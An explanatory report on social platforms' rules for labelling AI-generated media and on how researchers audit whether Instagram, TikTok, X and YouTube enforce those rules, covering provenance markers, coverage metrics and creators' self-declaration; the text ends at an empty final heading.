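# How platforms have enforced their labelling policies for AI-generated media

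## What the platforms promised to label and remove

Generative AI produces text, images, video or audio from a prompt, and people now post large amounts of its output to social media. Much of it is harmless, but some shows events that never took place or makes real people appear to say things they never said. Most viewers struggle to tell the more convincing examples from genuine recordings. In response, the largest platforms have promised since 2024 to label AI-generated media, so that viewers know what they are looking at, and to remove the most harmful fakes. The rules differ from platform to platform, and the companies have rewritten them several times.

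### The vocabulary of labelling

An *AI label* is a notice on or beside a post saying that AI generated or altered its image, video or audio. Instagram's label reads "AI info". A *creator label* is one that the uploader switches on, and TikTok's reads "Creator labeled as AI-generated". A *platform-applied label* is one that the platform adds after detecting AI use, and TikTok's reads "Contains AI-generated media".

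Platforms can most easily detect media made with their own AI tools, because they know where those files came from. For other files, they rely mostly on *provenance markers*, which are machine-readable signs of origin inside the file. Some markers are metadata, which is text stored alongside the picture or sound. For example, images from Meta's AI tool carry a metadata field that identifies them as made by a trained algorithm. *Content Credentials* are signed metadata with a fuller record of how the file was made and edited, in a format set by an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Images from Adobe's Firefly generator carry them. An *invisible watermark* is a slight pattern in the picture or sound itself that software can detect but people do not notice. Some other developers have adopted Google's watermark, SynthID.

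One file can carry several markers. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found both Content Credentials and SynthID in an image from Google's Gemini assistant. Their study, *Drowning in AI Slop* (the "Maastricht audit"), is a September 2026 preprint from Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen that has not yet been peer reviewed. It compares the rules and labelling records of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube.

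The last term is *deepfake*, which EU law defines as generated or altered media that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, which the Maastricht audit applies, "existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic clip of a flood in an invented town would therefore count, but a clip of a dragon over Paris generally would not. The definition does not depend on the uploader's intentions.

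### From removal to labels

Rules on manipulated media are older than the current AI tools. Twitter, now X, began labelling "deceptively altered" photos and videos in 2020, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also had a manipulated-media policy, which ExtremeTech described as four years old when Meta revised it in April 2024. Before the revision, the policy called for removal and covered only media altered with AI, not misleading clips edited by hand.

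By the end of 2023 the platforms still had no common approach. EU DisinfoLab (2023), a non-profit that studies disinformation, compared Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that their definitions differed. Only Facebook and TikTok mentioned artificial intelligence directly in their disinformation policies.

TikTok moved first on disclosure, before the 2024 wave of announcements. In March 2023, its *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) policy required uploaders to disclose synthetic or manipulated media that showed realistic scenes, for instance with a sticker or caption reading "fake" or "altered". In September, TikTok added a dedicated label for creators, which it presented as an easier way to comply (TikTok, 2023). Fortune (2024) observed that it was unclear how well TikTok had enforced the requirement in its first year.

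In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, a group of technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a voluntary pledge prompted by that year's elections. It now has 27 signatories, including Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Snap, TikTok and X, along with AI developers such as OpenAI. The accord covers recordings and pictures made with AI to deceive people about how a candidate, an election official or another central figure in a vote looked, sounded or behaved. It also covers AI-generated media that misinforms voters about when, where or how to vote.

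The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists eight commitments, including "seeking to detect" the distribution of deceptive AI election content, "seeking to appropriately address" what the companies detect, and being transparent with the public about how they address it. None of the eight, as the conference lists them, requires a label or sets a deadline or a detection rate. A signatory could remove a fake, label it or reduce its reach and claim to have addressed it appropriately. A signatory that missed most of the fakes on its service would not clearly have broken the accord. Platforms made firmer promises in their own rules.

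Those rules changed quickly that spring. Miguel (2024), a researcher at EU DisinfoLab, set out the sequence:

- On 6 February Meta announced that it would tag AI-generated images that it identified on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Until then it had labelled only photorealistic images from its own generator.
- On 18 March YouTube introduced a setting with which creators must disclose realistic altered or synthetic media. Journalists called this an honour system, although YouTube kept the option of adding a disclosure itself.
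- On 5 April Meta extended its plan to video and audio, and the new labels began to appear in May.
- On 9 May TikTok began to label AI-generated media from other companies' tools automatically. TikTok's *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024) described it as the first video-sharing platform to implement Content Credentials.
- X announced no change to its AI policy, which dated from 2023.

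LinkedIn signed the accord, but Pinterest is not listed as a signatory. Both are relevant to enforcement because the publication Indicator tested them alongside Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

Meta's change went furthest, because it affected which fakes were removed as well as how they were labelled. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) traces the change to a recommendation by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, in a case about an edited video of President Biden. From May 2024 Meta put a "Made with AI" label on media that carried industry-standard AI signals or that uploaders declared. It later changed the label to "AI info" after photographers objected to seeing it on lightly edited pictures. From July Meta stopped removing media under the manipulated-video rule alone, and took a fake down only if it broke another rule, such as those on voter interference,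 harassment or incitement. When fact-checkers rate AI content as false or altered, Meta shows it lower in the feed and covers it with a further notice.

Miguel called this a possible step backward, arguing that the remaining policies may not cover every harm a deepfake can do. But the old rule removed very little, since it excluded everything altered without AI, and the labels also cover images and audio, which the rule never did. Labelling does matter more after the change, however, because the AI label is the only thing Meta has promised to do about a deceptive video that breaks no other rule and that no fact-checker rates.

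### The rules as they stand

Labelling is widespread among social media companies and still far from universal. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, scraped 2,518 policy, help and news pages from 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds of the platforms explicitly described how they govern AI-generated content. The researchers sorted the measures into six kinds:

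- applying existing moderation rules to AI content
- disclosure and labelling
- restrictions specific to AI content
- limits on earning money from it
- safeguards on the platform's own AI tools
- educational resources and controls for users

According to the Maastricht audit's summary of that study, 18 of the 40 had labelling measures, and only a minority of platforms explained how they identify AI content. These counts are based on written policies, so they leave out platforms that label without announcing it and don't show whether platforms apply the labels they announce.

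All four platforms in the Maastricht audit are in the group that labels AI-generated media. The table combines the audit's comparison, dated 8 August 2026, with details from the companies' own pages.

| Platform | What uploaders must declare | What falls outside the duty | Does the platform add labels itself, and from which signals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that is digitally created or altered, with AI or otherwise | All images; cartoon-style video | Yes. Meta's own AI tools; industry-standard AI signals in the file |
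| TikTok | AI-generated or significantly edited media showing realistic-looking scenes or people | Media that does not look realistic | Yes. TikTok's AI effects; Content Credentials |
| X | Nothing in general; creators in its revenue-sharing programme must disclose AI-generated videos of armed conflict | All other AI-generated media | Yes. X does not say which signals it uses |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered; AI-generated music that is the main focus of a video | Unrealistic content; minor edits such as beauty filters; a creator's clone of their own voice | Yes. YouTube's AI tools; Content Credentials; an internal detection system |

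Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all require users to disclose AI-generated media when it looks realistic. This standard is close to the EU's definition of a deepfake but does not match it, and Instagram's policy differs most. Meta says the requirement does not apply to images on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. It may still label an image if its systems detect AI use, but it concedes that some AI content lacks the information needed to identify it. A user can therefore post a photorealistic AI image of a bombed hospital on Instagram, with its markers stripped out, without having to disclose that it is AI-generated. If the signals in a file indicate that AI modified the media rather than created it, Meta discloses this in a menu instead of on the post itself.

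YouTube's rule is the most detailed. *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires disclosure of, for example, a generated tornado approaching a real city or a clip that makes a real person appear to have been arrested, but not of someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. The rule now covers only AI, whereas the 2024 version covered realistic content that was "meaningfully altered or synthetically generated" with any tool. A convincing hoax made with conventional visual effects therefore seems no longer to need disclosure on YouTube, though Meta and TikTok would still expect the uploader to declare it.

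Creators can correct most automatic labels on YouTube by changing their answer to the AI question, but not if the video came from YouTube's AI tools, contains Content Credentials, or was labelled after manual review. If creators repeatedly fail to disclose AI use, they risk YouTube adding a label manually, removing the video, or suspending them from the programme that pays them. Meta mentions penalties for missing labels without specifying them.

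TikTok gives uploaders the most choice in how to comply. The guidelines that TikTok (2024) put into effect in May of that year let them use the built-in label or add a clear caption, watermark or sticker of their own, and the Maastricht audit found the same option in August 2026. A TikTok video without a platform notice can therefore still comply, which complicates any count of labels. The core duty is unchanged in the text that ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement* captured in September 2026.

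Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) allowed the company to label or remove misleading media. X later merged that policy into a broader one and told California's attorney general that the policy language remained intact. Yet X's *Authenticity* (2025) lists restricted reach, locked accounts and suspension among its enforcement options, but not labels, while X still reserves the right to label such posts in its general rules. X's written policy is therefore unclear on whether labelling is one of its sanctions.

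X has introduced its recent labels mainly through announcements by its executives and product teams. In January 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, announced a "manipulated media" label, but PetaPixel could find no information on how it worked. In March X launched a "Made with AI" label for creators, which is optional, according to Roboin's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026). The only compulsory rule, introduced the same month, applies only to creators who earn a share of X's revenue. According to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026), those who post an undisclosed AI video of armed conflict lose that income for 90 days, and permanently after a repeat offence. X relies on metadata from AI generators and on Community Notes, its crowd-sourced fact-checking system, to find violations.

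### What the platforms promise to remove

Platforms generally require labels on AI-generated media that looks real, and their removal rules cover media that deceives or harms. TikTok bans some AI content even when it is labelled. Its 2024 guidelines prohibited fake authoritative sources, fake crisis events, and false depictions of public figures being bullied or making endorsements. MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation* reports that the company later moved to a broader ban on content that misleads about matters of public importance or harms individuals. The broader wording can cover more fakes, but it makes TikTok's decisions harder for outsiders to check. TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* keeps the older examples and adds that the platform does not allow the likeness of anyone under 18, or of private adults who have not given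 permission.

X bans sharing deceptively altered or fabricated media as authentic if it could cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or do serious harm. X says it may take no action if it cannot reliably determine that media is misleading. YouTube applies its general Community Guidelines to all videos, AI-generated or not.

If an ordinary account posts a photorealistic AI video of a politician being arrested and presents it as news, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require the uploader to declare that it is AI-generated. TikTok may also remove the video as misleading on a matter of public importance, while Meta will remove it only if it breaks a rule other than the one on manipulated video. X does not require a declaration but may restrict or remove the video as deceptive media. If the uploader posts a still image of the same scene instead, TikTok still requires a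 declaration but Instagram does not.

### From written rule to visible label

Enforcing any of these rules takes a series of steps, and a failure at an early one puts more weight on those that follow.

1. Uploaders declare that they used AI.
2. Where they do not, the platform finds and reads the provenance markers in the file.
3. Where the file has no readable marker, the platform recognises the fake by other means, such as detection software, fact-checkers or user reports.
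4. The platform keeps AI labels off authentic photos and videos, and withdraws those it has applied by mistake.
5. It decides whether a fake calls for a label, for removal or for no action.
6. It provides enough staff and automated review to make those decisions across languages and while a post is still spreading.
7. It shows the label where viewers will notice it.
8. It publishes figures from which outsiders can check the results.

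## How to measure whether a labelling policy is enforced

Platforms publish too little data for outsiders to work out what share of AI-generated posts the platforms label. Most of the evidence comes from audits by researchers, journalists and non-profits. These audits differ in where they get their posts and who decides which posts are AI-generated, so two audits of the same platform can produce very different results without either being wrong.

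### Four figures and an invented example

An audit can report four basic figures:

- *Label coverage* is the share of AI-generated posts that carry an AI label.
- The *false-label rate* is the share of authentic posts that carry one.
- The *share of labels that are false* is the share of all AI labels that sit on authentic posts.
- The *share of labels directly visible* is the share that viewers see on the post itself, without opening a menu or description.

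The second and third figures sound alike but can differ widely. A hypothetical platform has 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are AI-generated and 9,000 are authentic. Its detector labels 400 of the AI-generated posts and 90 of the authentic ones. Coverage is 40% and the false-label rate is 1%, but 90 of the 490 labels, or about 18%, are false. Of the 9,510 unlabelled posts, 600 are AI-generated. That is about 6%, compared with 10% of all posts, so the lack of a label is only weak evidence that a post is authentic.

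A detector usually gives each file a score, and the platform labels files above some threshold. A stricter detector has a higher threshold, so the platform needs more evidence to label a file. The table adds a stricter and a looser detector to the example, again with invented numbers.

| | Stricter | Original | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated posts labelled, of 1,000 | 250 | 400 | 600 |
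| Authentic posts labelled, of 9,000 | 9 | 90 | 450 |
| Label coverage | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| False-label rate | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Share of labels that are false | 3% | 18% | 43% |
| Share of unlabelled posts that are AI-generated | 8% | 6% | 4% |

A platform can raise its coverage simply by lowering the threshold, so a coverage figure means little without a false-label rate beside it.

The share of labels that are false also depends on how common AI-generated posts are. If *p* is the share of posts that are AI-generated, *c* is coverage and *f* is the false-label rate, then:

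share of labels that are false = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose the original detector runs on a feed where 100 of 10,000 posts are AI-generated. It labels 40 of those correctly and 99 authentic posts wrongly, so 71% of its labels are false, although the detector has not changed. The share of false labels measured in a search for AI content therefore can't be applied to an ordinary feed.

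Coverage has even less effect when some labels are hidden behind a click. If viewers could see only 60% of the correct labels in the original example without clicking, a casual viewer might notice a label on just 24% of the AI-generated posts.

### Upload tests

In an upload test, researchers generate files with AI tools, post them without declaring AI use, and record which ones the platform labels. The researchers know the files are AI-generated because they made them.

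Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools made only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers checked each file for provenance markers, posted the files from an empty account with standard settings, looked for labels after 24 hours and deleted the posts. The publication Indicator ran a larger test in October 2025, with 516 posts on five platforms over three weeks. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI for its March 2026 follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

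These tests mainly measure whether a platform reads markers and acts on them. The test files are unusually easy to identify. In the Maastricht audit, 15 of the 17 carried machine-readable markers, and the researchers did nothing to remove them. Indicator itself called labelling known AI content relatively straightforward compared with catching deceptive fakes from tools that add no markers. A low score is therefore strong evidence of poor enforcement, but a high score is little evidence of how well the platform handles people who strip the markers out.

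The result can also depend on which AI tools the testers use. IPTC, the standards body behind the metadata field that Meta uses, notes in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that YouTube labelled every OpenAI file in Indicator's second test but missed some images from Meta AI. A test with only OpenAI files would have given YouTube a perfect score. Indicator found that the device used for uploading also affected the results. The testers posted only AI-generated files, so a platform that labelled every post would have scored 100%. Adding authentic photos would show whether a platform also labels authentic media as AI-generated.

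### Feed samples

In a feed sample, researchers collect posts that viewers come across in search results or recommendations, judge which are AI-generated, and check those for labels. Unlike an upload test, this method includes labels added by creators and files that have lost their markers.

The search terms used to collect posts affect the share found to be labelled. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a report from the research group AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) examined the top 30 results for hashtags on subjects such as health, history and the pope in Spain, Germany and Poland. They avoided hashtags about AI to find out what people see when they are not looking for it. Rijsbosch and colleagues used 15 general keywords, such as "war" and "police", and five about AI, such as "madewithai", and reported the results separately. Labels were much more common among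 the posts they found with AI keywords, possibly because people who mention AI in a caption are also more willing to declare it. A sample full of such posts would overstate how often other AI-generated posts are labelled.

Feed samples also depend on human judgement. Both teams counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs of it, so their counts leave out the most convincing fakes. If the platform misses these too, the measured coverage is too high. But platforms can also detect markers that viewers can't see. Rijsbosch and colleagues found five posts that carried a platform's AI label although the coders had seen no clear sign of AI. They took this as a hint that they had missed some sophisticated fakes, but some of the five could also be authentic videos that the platform labelled by mistake. Researchers can't reliably distinguish the two from a feed sample, so it is a poor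 way to measure false labels.

A feed sample also misses any enforcement that happened before it was collected, such as the removal of a deepfake within an hour of posting. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) rechecked posts that TikTok had recommended to a test account around Germany's 2025 election. Between 18% and 23% were unavailable within weeks. At the last check, 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. TikTok doesn't give reasons why posts become unavailable, so the study could not separate TikTok's removals from deletions by uploaders.

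### Reviews of a fixed set of accounts

Election researchers often begin with a list of accounts instead of a search. For *Artificial Elections* (2024), Romano, Schueler and colleagues examined what 38 French parties and coalitions posted from their official accounts on six platforms between 1 May and 28 June 2024. They counted an image as AI-generated only if their own inspection and three software tools all indicated that it was. The University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) introduced a broader tracker for the Dutch municipal elections, covering all posts by parties and candidates in 30 municipalities on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, along with national party accounts and selected influencers.

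Researchers who start with a full list of accounts do not depend on a search algorithm to choose posts, but they see only what those accounts publish. Euronews (2024) pointed out that the French study left out candidates' personal posts and material made by party supporters. Anonymous accounts are also missing, and they have more reason than official party pages to hide their use of AI.

A few prolific posters can also dominate the count. Romano and colleagues found 51 posts with AI-generated images but only 25 different images, and a single party, Reconquête, published 33 of the 51 posts. In the Dutch city of Lelystad, candidates of one party, the PVV, accounted for 37 of 46 AI items. If one such campaign team started using creator labels, label coverage would jump even if the platforms enforced their rules no differently. Comparisons over time have a similar problem. *Artificial Elections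 2.0* (AI Forensics, 2026) repeated the French method but included only parties standing in that year's municipal elections, so a difference between the two years may come from the change of parties.

### Tracing copies of one fake

Researchers can also take a single known fake, search for copies of it and compare what the platform did with each. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) tracked a deepfake of Mark Carney and found that X had labelled some viral copies "manipulated media" but not others. The footage was the same, so the video's content can't easily explain the difference, although a caption that exposes the fake could justify different treatment.

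Searching for copies of a known fake and checking whether they are labelled is the most direct test of whether a platform acts consistently once it knows about a fake. It doesn't measure what share of all AI-generated posts are labelled, and it leaves out fakes that nobody has exposed. Copies that the platform has already removed may not turn up in the search, which makes enforcement look worse than it was. But a famous fake attracts fact-checkers and journalists, so moderators probably pay more attention to its copies than to copies of an obscure one.

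### How far to trust the coders

When people judge the posts, two of them usually do so independently, and the audit reports how often they agreed. Stanusch and colleagues also hid labels and hashtags from their coders so that these could not influence the decision. The coders disagreed on about 10% of an initial sample and about 4% afterwards. A 4% disagreement is small compared with the share of TikTok results that contained AI imagery, which was roughly a quarter, but on Instagram that share was 5% at most, so the disputed posts could make up much of the category.

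Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the main part of the Maastricht audit, coders agreed on whether a post was a deepfake in 84% of cases, with a kappa of 0.68, which researchers conventionally call substantial. For one rare type of visible AI mark, they agreed on 99.6% of posts, yet kappa was zero. This happens if, for example, one coder ticks the box for two of 453 posts and the other never ticks it. They agree on the other 451, but coders who nearly always answer "no" would agree that often by chance. Even a high kappa does not prove that the coders were right, since both may miss the same fake.

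### Which posts needed a label

Coverage also depends on which posts an auditor thinks should carry a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues judged 177 of 500 posts to be generated or manipulated, but only 75 met their reading of the EU's definition of a deepfake. The Amsterdam researchers counted everything from realistic deepfakes to AI-made graphics. None of the four platforms they monitored requires uploaders to declare all of that, so an unlabelled post in their count may leave viewers uninformed without breaking any platform rule. An auditor has to apply the platform's own rule to judge enforcement, though the EU definition is better for judging whether that rule is wide enough.

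Auditors also differ on whether to count the captions that TikTok accepts in place of its own label. TikTok's labels appeared on 16% of AI videos in the German results that Stanusch and colleagues collected on 16 June 2025. Uploaders had disclosed another 22% in their own words or hashtags, and counting those raises the total to 38%. Rijsbosch and colleagues left captions out, partly because people scrolling past often do not see them.

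### Small samples

Even large audits can end up with few relevant posts. The Maastricht audit collected 10,722 posts and coders examined 500 of them, but its main figure for label coverage is based on only 43 deepfakes. Of these, 14 (33%) carried a label, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 47%. Forty-three deepfakes across four platforms are too few to rank the platforms. Stanusch and colleagues found only 13 different AI posts on Instagram, three of them labelled, for a 95% interval of about 8% to 50%.

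Those intervals assume that the posts are independent. When many posts come from one party or repeat the same image, the real uncertainty is larger. The intervals also don't account for coding mistakes or the choice of keywords.

### Why auditors have to scrape

Larger samples taken directly from the platforms would solve part of this problem. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. Meta and TikTok do this mainly through research interfaces that let approved researchers request posts in bulk.

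Bekavac and Mayer tested both interfaces by recording over 4,000 posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended to test accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, then searching for those posts through the interfaces. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and half of the Instagram ones. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. It has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would exclude about 2% of the Instagram sample.

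An approved researcher can download an AI-generated post through a platform's research interface without learning whether viewers saw an AI label on it. When Bekavac and Mayer opened one Instagram post, their browser received 236 data fields, but Meta's research interface supplied only 100. Fields whose names suggest AI detection reached the browser but not the research interfaces. The platforms do not document these fields, so Bekavac and Mayer had to infer their meaning from the names. Both companies also require researchers to delete data on posts that have since disappeared, which makes removals difficult to study.

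Rijsbosch and colleagues ruled out the official route for this reason and scraped the platforms, using software to copy what ordinary users receive. Stanusch and colleagues collected Instagram posts through an unofficial interface that left out AI labels, so they also ran the app on an automated phone and read the labels from each post's menu. Such methods are slow, and platforms often prohibit them. One researcher interviewed for *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) said she could get TikTok data this way, but not at scale. Scraping also recovers only what a platform sends to users. On X and YouTube, Rijsbosch and colleagues could see that a post had an AI label but generally not whether the creator or the platform had applied it, so they could not separate disclosure by creators from detection by the platform.

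## Labels that depend on uploaders and advertisers declaring AI use

The simplest way for a platform to find out whether a video is AI-generated is to ask the uploader. YouTube has labelled videos on this basis since 2024, and Instagram and TikTok also rely on uploaders' declarations. These declarations can identify files that have no provenance marker and that detection software would miss, but only if uploaders are honest and take the trouble to make them.

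On TikTok, uploaders switch on the creator label when they post. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) noted that TikTok uploaders cannot add or remove the label afterwards, whereas YouTube creators can usually change their disclosure. Instagram recently added a label for whole accounts, which suits people who post only AI media. On all three platforms, uploaders have to judge whether the result looks realistic and whether AI changed it enough to need a label.

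### Penalties for not declaring

YouTube threatens to remove repeat offenders' videos or stop paying them, while Meta does not specify its penalties. X has the most specific penalty, suspending revenue sharing for undeclared AI videos of armed conflict, but it applies to very few posts. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced it in March 2026, during what The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* described as a war pitting the United States and Israel against Iran.

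404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI Generated War Footage* (2026) points out that accounts can still share the videos on X. The penalty does not cover AI-generated still images. X relies on AI metadata and Community Notes to find violations, according to The Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage?*, so a creator who strips out the metadata risks the penalty only if other users notice the fake and write a note about it.

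Coverage of the announcement confirms the terms of the rule, but not whether X has since suspended anyone. X can stop paying an account without marking any of its posts, so outsiders can't count suspensions. Penalties at YouTube and TikTok are just as hard to count. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the EU database in which platforms log moderation decisions has no filter for labelling. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from checking how many uploaders declare AI use and whether those who don't can keep posting.

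### How often uploaders declare AI use

Stanusch and colleagues studied search results for 13 hashtags, on TikTok on 16 and 26 June 2025 and on Instagram on 18 June. Over 80% of the AI imagery they found was photorealistic, although some of those videos showed obviously impossible scenes, such as Donald Trump as a toddler.

On 16 June, 58% of the AI videos on TikTok had neither a label nor any disclosure in the uploader's own words. Stanusch and colleagues report 41% for 26 June, but their results for the three countries imply that nearly 60% were undisclosed that day too, so 41% may be the share that was disclosed. Instagram's results included too few AI posts for a useful comparison with TikTok.

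Creators added all but one of the labels on TikTok, so coverage depended almost entirely on who had posted the videos. On 26 June, 62% of the AI videos in the Spanish results had labels but 6% of those in the Polish results did, although TikTok's rules were the same in both countries. About 17% of videos that mixed AI imagery with ordinary footage had labels, compared with 53% of videos made entirely with AI.

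TikTok's risk assessment under the DSA had made the company seem more active, emphasising that it had labelled over 4 million AI-generated videos within a year. Later in 2025, TikTok said the platform had 1.3 billion labelled AI posts. These figures may cover different periods and regions, so they don't give the exact share of labels that TikTok applied itself, but they are consistent with creators having applied nearly all of them.

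Most of the AI videos in the TikTok search results came from accounts that posted almost nothing else. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed 354 such accounts on TikTok from 13 August to 13 September 2025. Agentic AI accounts use AI tools to produce posts in bulk, with little human work, and see which ones go viral. The 354 accounts published 43,798 posts in over 20 languages that month. The researchers found them through TikTok's recommendations to a test account. Those recommendations had begun to favour sexualised images of women, so the sample does not represent all AI posts on TikTok.

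The researchers' breakdown of labels covers 25,150 posts:

| What the post carried | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| No label or disclosure | 55.4% |
| Creator label | 30.3% |
| Creator's disclosure in the description | 11.7% |
| Label applied by TikTok | 1.4% |
| Hidden field suggesting that TikTok had judged the post not to be AI-generated | 1.2% |

The study treated every post from these accounts as AI-generated without judging each one, so the table may include a few authentic posts. That would not change the main result that TikTok itself labelled almost none of the posts from accounts that specialise in AI media.

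Only 10% of the accounts labelled or disclosed AI use consistently, 60% did so for only some posts, and about 30% never did. Stanusch and colleagues concluded that TikTok does nothing to enforce consistent labelling. Their data can't quite prove this, because they could not see any warnings that TikTok sent, and some accounts disappeared during the research, probably because TikTok removed them. But TikTok could tell from the labelled posts that an account used AI, so it could have asked the owner about the other posts or checked them itself. The number of unlabelled posts suggests that it rarely did so effectively.

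Withholding platform income would also have little effect on many of these accounts. Only 129 had enough followers for TikTok's payment programme, and just 13% of those accounts' posts met its other requirements. Some accounts made money by promoting products or seeking sponsors instead. A penalty like X's would cost them little, whereas removing posts or reducing their reach would affect all their sources of income.

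### Missing and unnecessary labels

Kuipers's thesis examined 12,315 videos whose creators were already open about using AI, through hashtags such as #aiart. The videos were posted between November 2023 and early 2025, about half on TikTok and half on YouTube Shorts. Even among these videos, only 52% of the Shorts and 37% of the TikToks had an AI label. TikTok had applied its own label to 1.5% of the TikToks in the sample, while YouTube did not show whether its labels came from creators or from the platform.

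Kuipers then checked 308 videos from each platform, half with labels and half without, against that platform's rules. On YouTube, 105 of the 154 labelled videos did not need a label, nearly always because they were clearly unrealistic, and 29 of the unlabelled videos needed one. On TikTok, only three of the labels were unnecessary, but Kuipers judged that 74 of the 154 unlabelled videos should have had a label.

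From these counts, Kuipers calculated that 67% of the TikToks that needed a label had one. Half of the checked videos had labels, compared with 37% of all the TikToks, so the adjusted figure for the full collection is lower, at about 54%. Kuipers read TikTok's rules as covering clearly unrealistic AI videos, which accounted for 85% of the 74 missing labels. TikTok's guidelines require labels only on realistic-looking scenes or people, and on that narrower reading about 11 of the 154 unlabelled videos broke the rule.

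Those 11 or so matter more than the rest. On both platforms, some of the unlabelled videos used the likeness of real people, altered footage of real events or showed invented scenes that looked real. The rules are meant to cover these cases, rather than videos that mislead nobody without a label, such as one of a talking cartoon cat.

Kuipers also found eight creators who posted on both platforms, one of whom had labels on almost all of their Shorts but almost none of their TikToks. This is only one case, but it suggests that habits or the design of the upload screen can matter as much as a creator's general attitude to disclosure.

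### The growing share of labels from platforms

By August 2026, creators no longer applied most of the AI labels on TikTok. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that creators had applied 37% of the AI labels in their TikTok sample and 42% of those in their Instagram sample. The table compares their TikTok figure with the earlier ones and excludes disclosures in captions.

| Study | TikTok posts examined | Share of AI labels that creators applied |
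|---|---|---|
| Kuipers | Videos with AI hashtags, November 2023 to early 2025 | 96% |
| Stanusch and colleagues | Top search results, June 2025 | All but one label |
| Stanusch and colleagues | Accounts that mass-produce AI posts, August to September 2025 | 96% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | Keyword searches, August 2026 | 37% |

The samples differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that platforms have become better at detecting AI media and that more AI tools may now add machine-readable markers, which the EU's AI Act requires. If TikTok labels posts that would otherwise have had no label, the creators' share falls even if they declare as much as before, so the drop does not mean that creators have become less honest.

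YouTube made a similar change in May 2026, when it introduced a system that labels AI videos even if creators don't declare them (The Next Web, *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*). Declaration still matters for files that automatic systems can't identify, but some of those files come from people who deliberately removed the markers.

### Whether declaring AI use costs creators an audience

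Critics argue that self-declaration rewards dishonesty, because people who want to pass off a fake as real will not declare it, and honest creators who declare AI use may lose viewers to competitors who hide theirs. There is much stronger evidence that deceptive uploaders fail to declare fakes than that honest creators lose viewers.

Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies (Carney, Riveros and Tully; Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer) as evidence that engagement can fall when posts carry AI labels, which they say could discourage creators from declaring AI use. However, Tubefilter (2026) refers to a 2025 study in which labels did not significantly change how users engaged with posts. In another 2025 study, simply telling people that AI had generated a post had little effect on how likely they said they were to engage with it.

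Data from the platforms also show little difference between labelled and unlabelled AI videos. Stanusch and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in engagement on TikTok in June 2025, and their follow-up found no meaningful link between labels and reach. Kuipers found that labelled videos got slightly fewer likes per view on both platforms, but the effect was negligible. Labelled TikToks had somewhat higher view counts, with an effect size of 0.11, where 0.1 counts as small.

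These comparisons can't show what would have happened to the same video without its label. Creators who label their work may be more experienced or make better videos, which could hide a loss of viewers caused by the label. On YouTube, most labels in Kuipers' data were in the expanded description, so many viewers would never have seen them. Finding no harm from those labels is weak evidence that the more prominent ones YouTube introduced in 2026 are harmless.

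Platforms can also discourage creators from declaring AI use. In November 2025, TikTok announced a control for people who want less AI-generated content in their feeds. If TikTok uses labels to decide which videos to show these people less often, creators who declare AI use will lose some of those viewers, while creators who conceal it will not. The studies from before the control can't measure this effect. TikTok could reduce the incentive to hide AI use by applying the same limits to undeclared AI-generated videos that it detects.

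Carelessness seems a better explanation for many accounts' missing labels in the 2025 data than fear of losing viewers, which doesn't seem to explain most of them. Most of the mass-production accounts labelled at least some of their posts. Among the accounts that disclosed AI use in descriptions, 85% did so within the first 80 characters, which viewers could see without expanding the text, and someone trying to hide AI use would hardly do that. Reminders or modest penalties might work on the careless accounts. Still, Stanusch and colleagues saw some creators remove AI hashtags for a day and then restore them, which suggests that a few were concerned about their reach.

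### Fakes that nobody has reason to declare

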